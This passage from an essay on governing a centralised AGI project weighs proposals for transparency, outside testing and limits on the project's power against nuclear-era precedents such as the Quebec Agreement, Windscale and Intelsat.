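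None of the seven features requires anyone to warn the public. Under them, information goes up to the board and the president, whereas the worst failures at Hanford and Mayak were failures to tell the neighbours. Protection for whistleblowers comes closest to this, and some existing audit reports would become public with the secrets removed. The features don't provide compensation for people the project harms. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration mostly outside her scope, apart from planning for an attempted coup inside the project.

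Kokotajlo's proposals would fill part of this gap. He wants AGI developers to publish what their best systems can do, along with their argument that those systems are safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers test the models under monitoring. The weights would stay secret. This is close to ACHRE's distinction between hiding how something works and hiding the danger it poses to people. The proposals would also give outsiders like Percy Bridgman a chance to object before the test rather than after.

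Forethought suggests two ways to limit the project's power. In one, the central project would only pre-train models and test their safety, and it would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would stop it from keeping AI to itself, but its own staff would still have the strongest version. In the other, several companies would keep developing AI separately, and each would need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. This second option resembles the American nuclear power industry, where a regulator could close a private plant, so it is closer to an arrangement with a good safety record than a secret state project is. However, an AI regulator would not be able to calculate risks as the nuclear industry can.

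Aschenbrenner wants allied democracies to join the American project and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent. In it, Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their nuclear work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because Congress, which did not know about the agreement, cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946. Macmillan was still trying to restore that cooperation when the Windscale reactor caught fire in 1957.

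Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a more open model for an international project. Its members invested together and voted in proportion to their shares, which at first gave the United States a majority. Published rules would protect allies better than a secret promise, and more governments could object to a dangerous step. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later set up a rival network, so an AI project modelled on Intelsat could easily fail to end the race with China.
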